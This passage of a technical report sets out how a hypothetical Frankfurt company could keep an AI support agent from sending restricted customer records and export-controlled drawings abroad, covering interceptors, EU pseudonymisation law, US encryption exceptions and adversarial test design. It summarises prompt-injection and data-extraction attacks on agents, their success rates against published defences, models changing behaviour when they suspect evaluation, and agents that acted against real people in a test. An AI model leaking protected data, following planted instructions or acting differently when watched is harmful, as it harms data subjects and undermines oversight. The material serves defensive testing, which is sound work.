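Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend pairing their monitor with a network rule that stops agents from opening their own connections. The Frankfurt company could let the agent's machine contact only the Frankfurt endpoint, the internal databases and the interceptor, which would make every outside tool call. The rule would block code written by the agent from connecting to a server in another country, and it would also block a fallback to a separate address in Virginia. Cloud providers sell controls for this purpose. *Beyond Training* lists private network endpoints for Amazon's Bedrock and a service perimeter for Google's Vertex AI.

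A firewall can't distinguish an email to Dublin from one to Detroit when both go through the same mail server. It also can't detect the rerouting that *HACO* documents, which happens behind a stable address. The company has to prevent that rerouting with a regional setting and a contract.

### Placing the computation in the permitted region

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company, gave up some model quality to keep its data in the country. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (De Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it built a system to search thousands of pages of filings for the provincial energy regulator. The company doesn't let sensitive regulatory data go to cloud services outside Canada. Many filings contain charts and figures, but the company's main model supplier offered image analysis only through servers abroad.

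The first version of the system left out visual content. A later version sends charts and figures to a different model, hosted in Canada, which describes them in text for the main agent. De Costa and colleagues say that this model reasons less well in general but can extract structured information from images. They don't measure how many errors it makes or compare its answers with those of the supplier's own image model. The main agent receives only the text, so it can't check the description against the original image.

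The loss from placement therefore depends on which models are available in the region, and it can shrink when a supplier opens a local endpoint. Dividing the work by task, as the Canadian company did, limits the loss to tasks that have no good local model. For the Frankfurt company, the main drawback would be longer waits at busy times.

A company can also use a stronger foreign model without giving it access to the data. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a scenario in which an external model proposes actions such as restarting a service or exporting diagnostic data. Sensitive context stays in the country, where local software rejects any proposal that would break a residency rule and carries out the rest with its own credentials. The scenario resembles CaMeL's separation of planning from data, but the paper presents it as a design case, not a test.

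Placement does not prevent transfers that are part of the task. An agent that runs entirely in Frankfurt can still email record A to Detroit, so the company also needs an interceptor.

### How much should a model decide?

Researchers disagree about whether a model should take part in these checks. Supporters argue that permission often depends on context, which fixed rules handle badly. Sentinel would block an email containing only drawing B because the agent had also read record A, while a good model could detect that the email contained nothing from A. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested a fixed filter that blocked any message containing a marked secret. The filter leaked nothing but also stopped four of five legitimate tasks.

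People who favour model judgement can also point to rapid improvement. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), a guard model trained to apply written policies let through fewer violations than Qwen3-14B without that training, and refused fewer harmless requests. If this improvement continues, models may block less often than fixed rules and still make fewer mistakes.

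Other researchers object to letting a model decide whether its own check runs. Shim and colleagues argue that if an agent has to recognise a privacy question before it applies a safeguard, anyone can bypass the safeguard by disguising the question. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls written instructions to a model "Pretty Please" requests and recommends fixed enforcement wherever someone can state the rule precisely. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) goes further and rejects any model in the enforcement path, whatever its failure rate.

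Current results give this side good reason for caution. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Claude Sonnet 5 broke the policy in over 98% of the risky cases when it hadn't seen the policy. When given the policy, it still broke it in 14.8% of cases from familiar domains and 13.2% from new ones, and it refused about 9% of harmless requests. Stronger models released since then may do better. Models are also inconsistent. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gave models the same case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and their answers were consistent only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. But it also found that fixed text rules missed reworded commands that a model could understand, while models gave in to phrases that sounded like authorisation.

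The objection to self-policing seems right, and it holds however good models become, because a model that chooses when to be checked can fail without leaving a sign. A model that judges context well is just as useful when code calls it every time, and doing so adds little overhead. FlowSeal added about 37% to the running time and less than two cents per run.

The case for banning models from the check is weaker. Most of a location decision consists of looking up the receiver's country and the countries where the data is allowed, and a model adds nothing there. But a lookup can't determine whether a paraphrased email draws on record A. A model can help with that question, and better models should make fewer mistakes, though each email wrongly marked safe would still be a forbidden transfer.

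The Frankfurt company can often avoid the question by having the agent draft the Detroit email in a new context that holds only drawing B. A fixed rule can then let the email through.

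## Deciding what may cross after redaction, summary or encryption

The agent can draft the Detroit email in a new context because the email needs nothing from record A. Other tasks need restricted data. Suppose a manager in Dublin asks how many customers reported vibration last year. The agent counts the complaints in 400 customer records, one of which must stay in Germany while the other 399 may go to Ireland. A result may go only where all its sources may go, so the answer, 37, must also stay in Germany, even though it reveals nothing about any customer.

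Under that rule, the set of permitted countries can only shrink, so a company that never loosens a label will block more and more harmless results. Declassification loosens the limit by giving the result of a defined transformation a label of its own. If x is the data, T the transformation and R the set of extra countries approved for its results, the new label is

L(T(x)) = L(x) ∪ R.

For the count, R could be {Ireland}. Choosing R requires a legal judgement about whether the limit still applies to the result, and a technical judgement about whether the transformation removed what the limit protects. One judgement can be wrong even when the other is right. A company may delete every name and find that the law still covers the remaining data. It may also have permission to send anonymous totals, but send one that reveals a single person's salary.

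### Redaction before the model call

Guda and colleagues describe identity-checking agents that never send a customer's documents to the model. Software first extracts the fields that the decision requires, then deletes any identifying details in them or replaces those details with tokens such as "customer 7". It then removes any free text, classifies what is left and checks whether that class of data may go to the model. If so, the software records evidence of the redaction and passes the fields on. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person. The table that links tokens to identities and the redaction software, which has to read the original documents, both stay in the company's own environment.

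Extracting fields is safer than deleting names from a whole document. A filter could remove the customer's name from the French complaint but leave a sentence about the only paper mill in a certain village, which could still identify the customer. A form with fields only for turbine model, operating hours and fault type would leave that sentence out. Stalla-Bourdillon (2026), in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, similarly questions whether removing direct identifiers and blurring a few other details is enough to anonymise search queries, which increasingly look like chatbot prompts.

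The drawback is that the model can use only information that fits the form. If the customer mentions that the noise began after a lightning strike, the model never receives that clue. In Guda and colleagues' deployment, cases that didn't fit the form went to human reviewers, who handled about a fifth of all cases, including those referred for other reasons. The proxy also leaves a small risk of prompt injection, because an attacker can put instructions inside a field that the software extracts.

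Guda and colleagues conclude that the text reaching the model is no longer personal data, and that the residency obligation therefore does not apply to the outside endpoint. Their agents handled American consumer credit. The conclusion is doubtful for European customers, because the company still holds the table that links "customer 7" to a name.

### Pseudonymised data after *EDPS v SRB*

Replacing names with tokens is a form of pseudonymisation. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) addresses when pseudonymised data counts as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular and sent some of the comments, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive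 their data, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, the data might not be personal data for that recipient. But the court held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could. The court sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

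The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) suggest that the Frankfurt company cannot use the Virginia endpoint just by replacing the name in record A with a code. When one organisation processes data on behalf of another, the test is whether the client can identify the people. In the guidelines' example, a retailer sends excerpts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The retailer can identify the customers, so the excerpts are personal data for the agency too. By contrast, a research institute that receives coded hospital records and decides for itself how to use them may rely on its own inability to identify the patients.

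A model provider that only answers the company's prompts is in the same position as the agency. The coded record is therefore still personal data at the Virginia endpoint, and under the guidelines the GDPR's transfer rules apply to it. Deleting the codes may not change this, because if the company keeps the original record, it can often match an unusual combination of operating hours and fault dates to one customer. The guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026 according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final version may differ. Until the final version is published, the company should treat coding as protection against harm and leave the label on record A unchanged.

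Court decisions since the ruling have been similarly cautious. Stalla-Bourdillon describes a February 2026 judgment by France's highest administrative court about two health databases. One held 4 million patient codes and the other about 78 million customer identifiers from pharmacies. Both were revealing even without names, because they included ages, illnesses, medicines and the dates of visits or purchases. The French regulator had found that someone with a spreadsheet and the companies' own code lists could trace an individual's treatment. The court agreed that the data was personal, even though nobody had worked out an identity. A turbine's dated service history is less sensitive, but it can single out a customer in the same way.

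In the same month, the UK Court of Appeal ruled on a cyberattack against the retailer DSG. The attackers had taken card numbers and expiry dates, mostly without names, and DSG argued that these weren't personal data in the attackers' hands. The court held that a company must protect data it can link to people, even if the attackers can't make that link.

The European Commission tried to change the law in November 2025 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under its new definition, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states rejected that change. An April 2026 draft, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), instead asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others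 from identifying people. An earlier Council of the EU paper shows that several governments doubted whether the Commission had correctly captured the court's case law.

In October 2026, the member states agreed a position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. White reports that negotiations still had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its position. Any rule in the company's checker that relies on pseudonymisation therefore needs a review date.

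### When a summary still reveals its source

Summaries and totals look safer than coded records because they leave out most of the detail. The EDPB's draft gives three tests for whether a result is anonymous:

- No combination of details in it belongs to only one person.
- Nobody can match it to other data about the same person.
- Nobody can use it to infer something specific and meaningful about an individual.

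A result that passes all three tests is safe to treat as anonymous. One that fails any of them needs further analysis, because a failure doesn't always mean someone can be identified.

Totals can fail the inference test when combined. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers, and that the five in the product team earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can subtract one from the other to learn that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. A checker that released only totals covering at least five people would have released both totals.

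A text can also reveal information through what it omits. The EDPB describes a staff survey in which everyone in a team answers and no score is above 3 out of 5, so the manager learns that every member is critical. Shim and colleagues used omission to attack agents. An outsider gives the agent a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone and asks it to clean the page up. The entries that the agent refuses to delete are the true ones, so the outsider can identify them without the agent writing down a secret. With live email and document accounts, the attack obtained 34.7% of the protected items from an agent whose defence relied on a model's privacy reasoning, and none when FlowSeal checked each release.

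The draft guidelines describe a comparison that suits summaries well. The same process produces one summary from the full set of records and another with one customer's record left out. If someone can draw the same conclusion about that customer from both summaries, the conclusion doesn't depend on the customer's data. "Bearings in this model often wear out after 20,000 hours" would probably appear in both, whichever record was left out. "A turbine near Lyon has failed three times since March" would disappear without the Lyon customer's record, so it still contains that customer's information.

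The Frankfurt company could run this comparison by having the model write the summary with and without the record. A language model's wording varies from run to run, so the company would need several summaries of each version to tell the record's effect from chance. Testing every record in a summary of thousands would be expensive, so the company might test only the records of unusual customers, who are the easiest to recognise.

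Language models also help people who are trying to identify the customer. The EDPB expects AI, and agents in particular, to reduce the time and money needed to re-identify people, partly by collecting and combining public information from many places. Its guidelines don't measure any reduction so far, but the EDPB notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary computers, so a company can't rely on the effort to deter anyone.

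The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymous data from time to time and leaving a safety margin. The margin matters more for a transfer, because the company can't undo it by giving the data a stricter label later. A contract in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone is useful. However, the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal prohibition and wants it used only in addition to technical measures.

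### Encryption and the export exceptions

American export law has an exception for encrypted transfers in both the Commerce Department's rules and the State Department's rules. The Commerce Department's rules cover most commercial and dual-use technology but exclude anything that the State Department exclusively controls. The State Department's rules cover defence articles. Drawing B comes under the Commerce Department's rules, but a drawing of a military engine might not.

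Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology is not an export if all of these conditions hold:

- The technology is unclassified.
- It stays encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's security boundary within its own country, to the recipient or the recipient's equivalent boundary.
- No third party receives the means to decrypt it.
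- The encryption meets a US federal standard, FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with proper key management, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo.

The State Department's version, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, is stricter. It also forbids sending the data from an embargoed country or intentionally to a person in one. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorised to receive the data. Both rules disregard countries that the data only passes through on the internet, and neither treats access to the encrypted data alone as an export.

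These exceptions are useful for storage. The Frankfurt company could keep an encrypted backup of drawing B on a rented disk in India without this counting as an export under US law, as long as it met the other conditions and gave nobody else the key. Its own rules block B from India in any form, so it would first have to add a row for encrypted copies. It would also have to check European export law, because the American exceptions don't apply there.

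A model call is different because an ordinary language model works on readable text, so a machine at the endpoint has to decrypt the drawing first. If the provider is a third party, giving it the key breaks the exception. If the provider is the intended recipient, encryption protects the drawing in transit, but a foreign company then holds a readable copy, which is what the export licence was meant to control. Ordinary web encryption has the same limit because it ends at the provider's server.

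It is less certain whether the exception covers a company that runs the model on its own machine abroad. The rules allow the sender and the recipient to be the same, so the transfer might qualify. But once the machine decrypts the drawing, any foreign employee or contractor who can view it may receive a release of the technology. The company should get legal advice before relying on this arrangement.

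For personal data, the EDPB's draft likewise distinguishes encryption from anonymisation, because encryption is meant to let someone recover the original. Encrypting record A limits who can read it, but the company still has to consider whether anyone else could decrypt it.

### Who may approve a loosening

The source of a limit determines who may loosen it. The company's export-control office can decide that a sentence about drawing B contains no controlled technology. Record A's list of countries comes from a contract with the customer, so even a result that is anonymous under the GDPR may need the customer's agreement. Where the company has authority to decide, it can leave each decision to fixed code, a separate model or a person.

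Fixed code is consistent, but it typically fails because it checks the form of the data instead of its meaning. A rule requiring a minimum group size would have released both salary totals, and it would make the same mistake with any similar pair.

FlowSeal decides whether to release a message by using a separate model to compare the paraphrase with its source. This check typically fails by passing text that is harmless alone but revealing to a particular recipient, because the model has no information about what else the recipient has read, such as a salary report.

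A human reviewer can ask why the information is needed in Bangalore, read the contract and take responsibility for the decision. But people who face too many requests approve them out of habit, and a tired reviewer is unlikely to check what subtracting one total from another would reveal.

The Frankfurt company should combine human approval, code and a model. A person approves a kind of transformation in advance, along with its recipients, purpose and expiry date. Code applies that approval to each message and blocks anything outside it. A model may then refer an allowed message to a person, but it may never release a blocked one. The company loses some time if the model refers too many messages, but any problem the model misses would also have got through with the code alone.

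### A summary of drawing B for Bangalore

Suppose the Bangalore sub-agent is handling a payment query on record C and asks why the customer's repair bill has gone up. The support agent has drawing B open and drafts a three-sentence reply. The part and its details are invented.

| Candidate sentence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The bill is for one replacement bearing, catalogue number 4471." | allow | the public catalogue and the payment record already contain this |
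| "The new bearing needs a clearance of 0.08 mm at the third stage." | block | the measurement comes from the drawing and would help someone make or fit the part |
| "The new bearing costs more because it withstands higher temperatures." | refer | it has no measurements, but it may reveal an unpublished design change |

American export rules generally don't cover published information, but someone other than the agent must confirm that the catalogue is public. As with the Detroit email, the company can avoid the question by having the agent write this sentence in a new context that contains only the catalogue and record C.

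The clearance is the most dangerous detail, but a filter that searched for names, pictures or drawing numbers would let the sentence through because it contains none of them. Encrypting the sentence wouldn't help, because the sub-agent's model has to read it.

The sentence about temperatures goes to the export-control office, which can approve it if the same claim appears in a published brochure. If the claim hasn't been published, the agent can write "The customer ordered the newer version, which costs more", which answers the payment query without describing the design.

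Before approving any of this, the office should also check what Bangalore has received so far. A remark about temperature this week, one about a new coating next week and later the name of the coating's supplier could together describe the improvement, even if each remark was harmless when the office approved it. The checker therefore needs a record of everything it has released about drawing B to each recipient, much like the running totals the bulk-data rules require.

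## Testing the whole system as an adversary would

Even if the export-control office approves every sentence of the reply to Bangalore, a copy of drawing B could still reach Dublin in a trace. Controls that pass their own tests may still leave gaps between them. The Frankfurt company therefore has to test the model, tools, labels, interceptor and network together, and search for breaches as persistently as someone who wanted the data.

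Testers need to check how an agent handles data as well as whether it finishes its task. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), two government AI safety institutes, tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding. Singapore AISI reports that agents could complete such tasks and still mishandle the data.

### Setting up the test

The company starts by writing down the claim it wants to test. "The agent respects data residency" is too vague for a test to disprove. A testable claim specifies the data, the receivers and the configuration, for example, "With this model, these tools and these rules, nothing derived from record A reaches a receiver outside Germany, France and Ireland." The company should also set its pass criteria before testing, because it's easy to find excuses for a breach afterwards. Tian and colleagues stored the design of each confirmatory test in a time-stamped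 record before they collected its data.

Next, the company replaces the real records with invented ones, each carrying markers that appear nowhere else. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits whether private examples in a model's prompt leak into its answers, uses three kinds of marker: random strings of characters, rare words, and false facts such as "The sun rises from the west". The invented record A could contain a random code and the statement that the customer cools the bearings with olive oil. Software can find the code easily, but a summary will probably leave it out. The olive oil is more likely to survive a summary or a translation. Records A, B and C each need their own markers, changed every session, so that the company can tell which record leaked and when. The invented drawing must contain no real controlled technology, or a test transfer to India could be an illegal export.

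The company then sets up its own receivers in known places, such as mail servers in Dublin and Detroit, a stand-in for the fallback endpoint in Virginia, and a sub-agent in Bangalore. The receivers log everything that arrives. Simulated tools are enough for testing tool calls alone. *The Framing Gap* (2026) used a made-up string that unlocked nothing as the secret, and its tools recorded what the agent tried to send without sending it. Its one test on a real product used the researchers' own account and a destination they owned. But simulated tools can't reveal a fallback or a hole in the firewall, so the company also needs real receivers.

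The test network should have no connection to anyone else's systems. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during one of its cyber tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

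Like the company's test of the model alone, this test pairs each forbidden transfer with an allowed one that differs in one respect, such as the recipient's country or clearance, or the attached data.

The company should first run the forbidden cases with its controls switched off, to confirm that the test can produce a breach. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a defence in three simulated applications. In one of them, no attack succeeded even without the defence, because the small model read the planted instructions but did not follow them. The lack of successful attacks with the defence on was therefore no evidence that the defence worked. If the Frankfurt agent never tries to send record A to Detroit, the company can submit that call directly to the interceptor, without using a model.

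During the test, the company records the data at the four points that Dong and colleagues distinguish: the call the model generated, the version the check let through, the call the software carried out and the data the receiver got. The company also needs to record network traffic, because the forced fallback in the home-automation experiment showed up only there. It should keep the agent's own account only for comparison. In Dong and colleagues' tests, searching the agents' prose for an admitted exception to the policy would have missed all 26 sessions in which the two DeepSeek models leaked data.

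### Changing the conditions

The company first tests ordinary work and then changes one condition at a time.

- Missing metadata: the tester removes record A's list of countries or a recipient's location. The system should block the transfer or refer it to a person.
- Long sessions: the forbidden request comes after many permitted ones, since correct precedents can make a model careless. Some sessions should be long enough for the agent program to condense its history, because that can involve another endpoint.
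- Delegation: the agent hands part of the task to the sub-agent, which then has a reason to pass the data on.
- Deadline pressure: a customer whose turbine has stopped demands an answer within the hour.
- An overloaded endpoint: a relay in front of the Frankfurt endpoint reports that it is full. In other sessions, the input is too long for the model.
- A tool that changes region: a test tool's registered location switches from Ireland to the United States between two calls, and the checker should block the second call. In a harder version the tool moves but the register stays the same. The checker can't block that transfer, so this version measures how long the company takes to notice.
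- Hostile content: a complaint, an attachment or a tool's result contains text written to make the agent break a rule.

When an agent delegates work to other agents, the test should also monitor what those agents receive. *AgentLeak* (2026) found that leaks between cooperating agents often stay inside their messages and shared memory, where an audit of the final answer misses them. A prototype filter on these internal channels reduced leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell by 4.7 percentage points. The Frankfurt company should therefore log the sub-agent's inbox and any shared notes as well as outgoing email.

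Hostile tests should try to send a record to an outsider, add restricted data to a permitted message, make the agent skip a safeguard such as redaction, and redirect an email it was already going to send. Redirection deserves particular attention. *MetaPI* (2026), which generates attacks from existing agent benchmarks, found that attacks that changed an action the agent was already going to take applied to fewer tasks than attacks that added a new action, but succeeded more often where they applied. When a GPT model played the attacker, it succeeded only 29% of the time because its safety training made it refuse to write the attacks. A company that tested its agent with such a model could mistake these refusals for a strong defence.

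An agent might also handle a deadline and a full endpoint correctly when each occurs alone, but fail when they occur together. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, so the company can test every pair at least briefly.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) discusses the problem this poses for oversight. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this suspicion shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2.

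### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Breach rate per transfer | share of opportunities for a forbidden transfer that end with the data at a forbidden receiver |
| Breach rate per session | share of sessions with at least one breach |
| Wrongful blocks | share of allowed transfers that the system stops |
| Completed tasks | share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly without a breach |
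| Time to detection | time from the data's arrival at a forbidden receiver until a responsible person gets an alarm |

The breach rates per call and per session can be very different. If record A is in the context for 40 model calls, the endpoint could switch to Virginia on any of them. At a breach rate of 0.1% per call, and if the calls are independent, 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ = 3.9% of such sessions would contain at least one breach.

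The amount of data leaked in each breach also matters. In one test by Shim and colleagues, 18.8% of runs leaked something but only 14.3% of all protected items leaked, so some runs revealed only part of the data. They also measured how early in the conversation leaks occurred. A leak in the first exchange leaves staff less time to step in than one at the end of a long session.

A session counts towards the breach rate only if the forbidden transfer had a real chance to happen, so the company should report crashed sessions separately. It should also count how often the system asks a person for approval, because an agent could avoid wrongful blocks by asking about every email.

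To measure time to detection, the company has to plant breaches, because a successful test produces no others. It lets a marked record through to its own receiver in Detroit, without telling the staff who watch the alarms, and times their response. A system can log a breach quickly without detecting it quickly. In the home-automation system that Zhan and colleagues tested, a command and its confirmation took 117 milliseconds on average, fast enough for a monitor to stop a door lock that needs about 500 milliseconds to turn. Once an email has left, there is no such delay in which to stop it, so detection can only limit what follows.

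### Catching a paraphrase

Searching for exact copies takes the least effort of any check, but the matching rules need some care. Dong and colleagues' software converted both texts to a standard form before comparing them, and it counted an age as a match only when the number stood alone, so that "42" would not match part of "1423". Such a search still misses reworded information, such as a message to Detroit saying that "the client near Lyon uses cooking oil as a coolant".

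A language model can compare each received message with the marked records to check whether the message reveals anything from them. Because the records are invented, the model can run in any country. In a test with the agent framework CrewAI, *AgentLeak* combined this check with software that recognises names and other identifying details. Together, they caught every leaked item across five model families.

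However, judges disagree, and this matters most when breaches are rare. Shim and colleagues had three models judge the same kind of test. The measured leakage was 52.2%, 50.5% and 50.7% for a weak defence, and 0.5%, 1.0% and 0.8% for FlowSeal, so changing the judge could double the FlowSeal result. A company trying to show a breach rate below 0.1% can't leave the count to a model with errors of that size. People should read every message that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. Human reviewers can disagree too, as Singapore AISI and Korea AISI warn, so the company needs written examples of what counts as a leak.

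Data can also influence a message without appearing in it. To find such cases, the company can change one fact in record A, for example by raising the number of earlier bearing failures from zero to three, and keep everything else the same. If the agent then orders a different part from Detroit, the order may depend on A.

The comparison needs a baseline because a model's wording varies anyway. Dong and colleagues gave two models customer profiles that differed only in income, which the models were not allowed to use. The resulting tool calls differed in 58 of 60 pairs with different incomes, but also in all 120 pairs with the same income, so these differences don't by themselves show a leak. The product tier offered, where an effect of income would matter most, was "standard" in all 60 calls. In a separate control, the researchers allowed income to determine the tier, and the models applied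 the rule in all 30 calls, which showed that the test could detect an influence of income.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a breach and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no breach in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

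If the true failure rate were above this bound, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%. The last column below shows how many failures to expect in 1,000 real transfers if the true rate equaled the bound.

| Trials without a breach | Upper bound on the breach rate | Chance of at least one breach in 1,000 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | almost certain |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 63% |
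| 58,400 | about 0.005% | 5% |

The middle row follows from 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63. At a breach rate of 0.1%, an agent that makes 1,000 such transfers a week would probably break the rule in its first week. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but 3,000 clean trials aren't enough to show that. A single breach in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

These figures depend heavily on the trials being independent. If the company writes 30 scenarios and runs each ten times, it has 300 runs but perhaps not 300 independent trials. In the worst case, all ten runs of a scenario would always have the same result, so the company would have evidence from only 30 trials and the bound would be 9.5%. A test without breaches can't show how much breaches cluster within scenarios, so it is safer to count scenarios than runs. Repeating the same input adds no evidence about a fixed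 rule in code, because the rule gives the same answer every time.

Dong and colleagues give a similar warning about their leak rate under the strictest policy. The rate's 95% interval, 14.2% to 44.4%, accounts for chance variation in those 30 sessions but not for the effect of different prompts or customer profiles.

The calculation also changes when someone repeats the same request. Tian and colleagues show that if some items are easier to release than others, the average success rate overstates the chance that repeated requests will release a particular item. Narisetty and colleagues report, for example, that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Apparently, every attempt failed on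 some targets, while a few attempts were enough on others. The company should therefore measure how often repeated requests succeed instead of calculating the risk from a single average.

### When the opponent adapts

The bounds apply only if future transfers resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker can choose a different kind. Suppose one complaint in 10,000 contains a combination of words that makes the agent send record A abroad. A test of 3,000 random complaints has only a 26% chance of including such a complaint. An attacker who finds the combination can put it in every complaint they send, and each one will cause a breach even if the test found none.

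Tests against adaptive attackers try to account for this. The attacker knows the defence, sees whether each attempt works and revises the next one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in this way. Most of the original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that relied on special prompts had let through only about 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing against any one adaptive attack is enough to show that a defence isn't robust, even if it does well on average over many attacks.

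Two papers found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, and got past four of them. One of the four, a classifier built to detect planted instructions, had blocked every fixed attack but missed 28% of the new ones.

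Progent, which checks each tool call against rules outside the model, was the defence that held. Narisetty and colleagues tested it separately with a small open model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time with Progent, down from 25.8% without it, and an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But with Progent the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

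This is encouraging evidence for enforcement outside the model, but there isn't much of it. Narisetty and colleagues used one kind of adaptive attack, and they suspect it was weak because the wording aimed at Progent also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which the Frankfurt company should worry about most because its agent has permission to send email. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on the same approach. More recently, *MetaPI* tested several defences with DeepSeek V4 Flash and found none that combined strong security with good task performance under adaptive attack.

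An agent that resists most single attacks can still fail when an attacker keeps trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks against 22 models. More than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. But with a selected set of those attacks, ten queries were enough to produce nearly every targeted violation in most models. Attempts to extract confidential data succeeded 29.8% of the time when the instructions came through outside content and 7.8% when the attacker addressed the agent directly.

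*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that also required attackers to leave no sign of the attack in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may do better, but even a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts, and an attacker can easily send 200 complaints to a support agent.

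Repairing a system after each test can also give a false sense of progress. Shim and colleagues examined three versions of a defence that an automated search had strengthened against known attacks. Leakage under one known attack fell from 3.4% of protected items in the first version to 1.2% in the third, but leakage under one of the researchers' new attacks rose from 31.8% to 51.8%. The Frankfurt company should therefore hide some test cases from the people who build the defences, and replace those cases once the builders have seen them.

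### What a proof adds

A proof about the enforcement code can cover every input, including attacks nobody has thought of. Shim and colleagues proved that FlowSeal can let a message derived from a protected record reach an unauthorised recipient only if its content checker wrongly marks the message as safe. The result doesn't depend on which model runs the agent.

The exception matters because the content checker is itself a language model. The small leaks in FlowSeal's tests therefore don't contradict the proof. The proof also assumes that every outgoing message passes through the interceptor, so the theorem doesn't apply to a trace that goes to Dublin by another route.

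For the Frankfurt company, the most useful theorem would be that the interceptor never carries out a call to a receiver that the data's label excludes. The company would still have to test four assumptions: that data cannot bypass the interceptor, that the labels are correct, that the recorded locations are correct, and that the code in use is the code covered by the proof.

For a simple country rule, checking every case can replace both the proof and the statistics. Records A, B and C form seven possible combinations, and the first Frankfurt table has six destinations, which makes 42 cases. Adding whether the recipient has clearance and whether record C's 24 hours have run out makes 168, which software can check in moments. Software can't check every case when it has to judge whether a paraphrase reveals record A, because the possible paraphrases are endless.

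### The test plan for Frankfurt

The company tests the claim that, in the configuration it will deploy, nothing derived from A, B or C reaches a receiver that its rules forbid. It starts with the 168 cases, then runs 500 pairs of sessions for each row below, varying the customer, fault, language and order of events so that no two pairs are alike.

| Condition | Forbidden transfer | Allowed twin |
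|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | customer details from A to the engineer in Detroit | drawing B to the same engineer, who has clearance |
| Missing metadata | a copy of A without a label to Dublin | a labelled copy of A to Dublin |
| Long session | a tenth drawing, not cleared, to Detroit after nine cleared ones | a tenth drawing that is cleared |
| Delegation | C from the Bangalore sub-agent to a model in Singapore | C from the sub-agent to the Indian payment company |
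| Deadline | the customer's phone number to Detroit for an urgent call | the same number to the colleague in Dublin |
| Full endpoint | a model call containing A to Virginia | a call containing only B to Virginia, where only cleared staff have access |
| Tool changes region | a complaint from A to a translation tool that has moved from Ireland to the United States | the same complaint to a tool that has moved from Ireland to France |

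That makes 3,500 forbidden cases and 3,500 allowed ones. Shim and colleagues paid 11 cents per run with FlowSeal and an inexpensive model. At that rate, all 7,000 sessions would cost less than $800. Writing 3,500 pairs that really differ will probably cost far more.

Hostile content gets a separate test, because a breach rate means little against an opponent who adapts. A team that didn't build the system gets two weeks with its rules and code. The team tries to move record A to an outside mailbox, drawing B to India and record C to Singapore, without the agent's final answer showing any sign of it. It uses both people and models, and first shows that it can reach each goal with the controls off.

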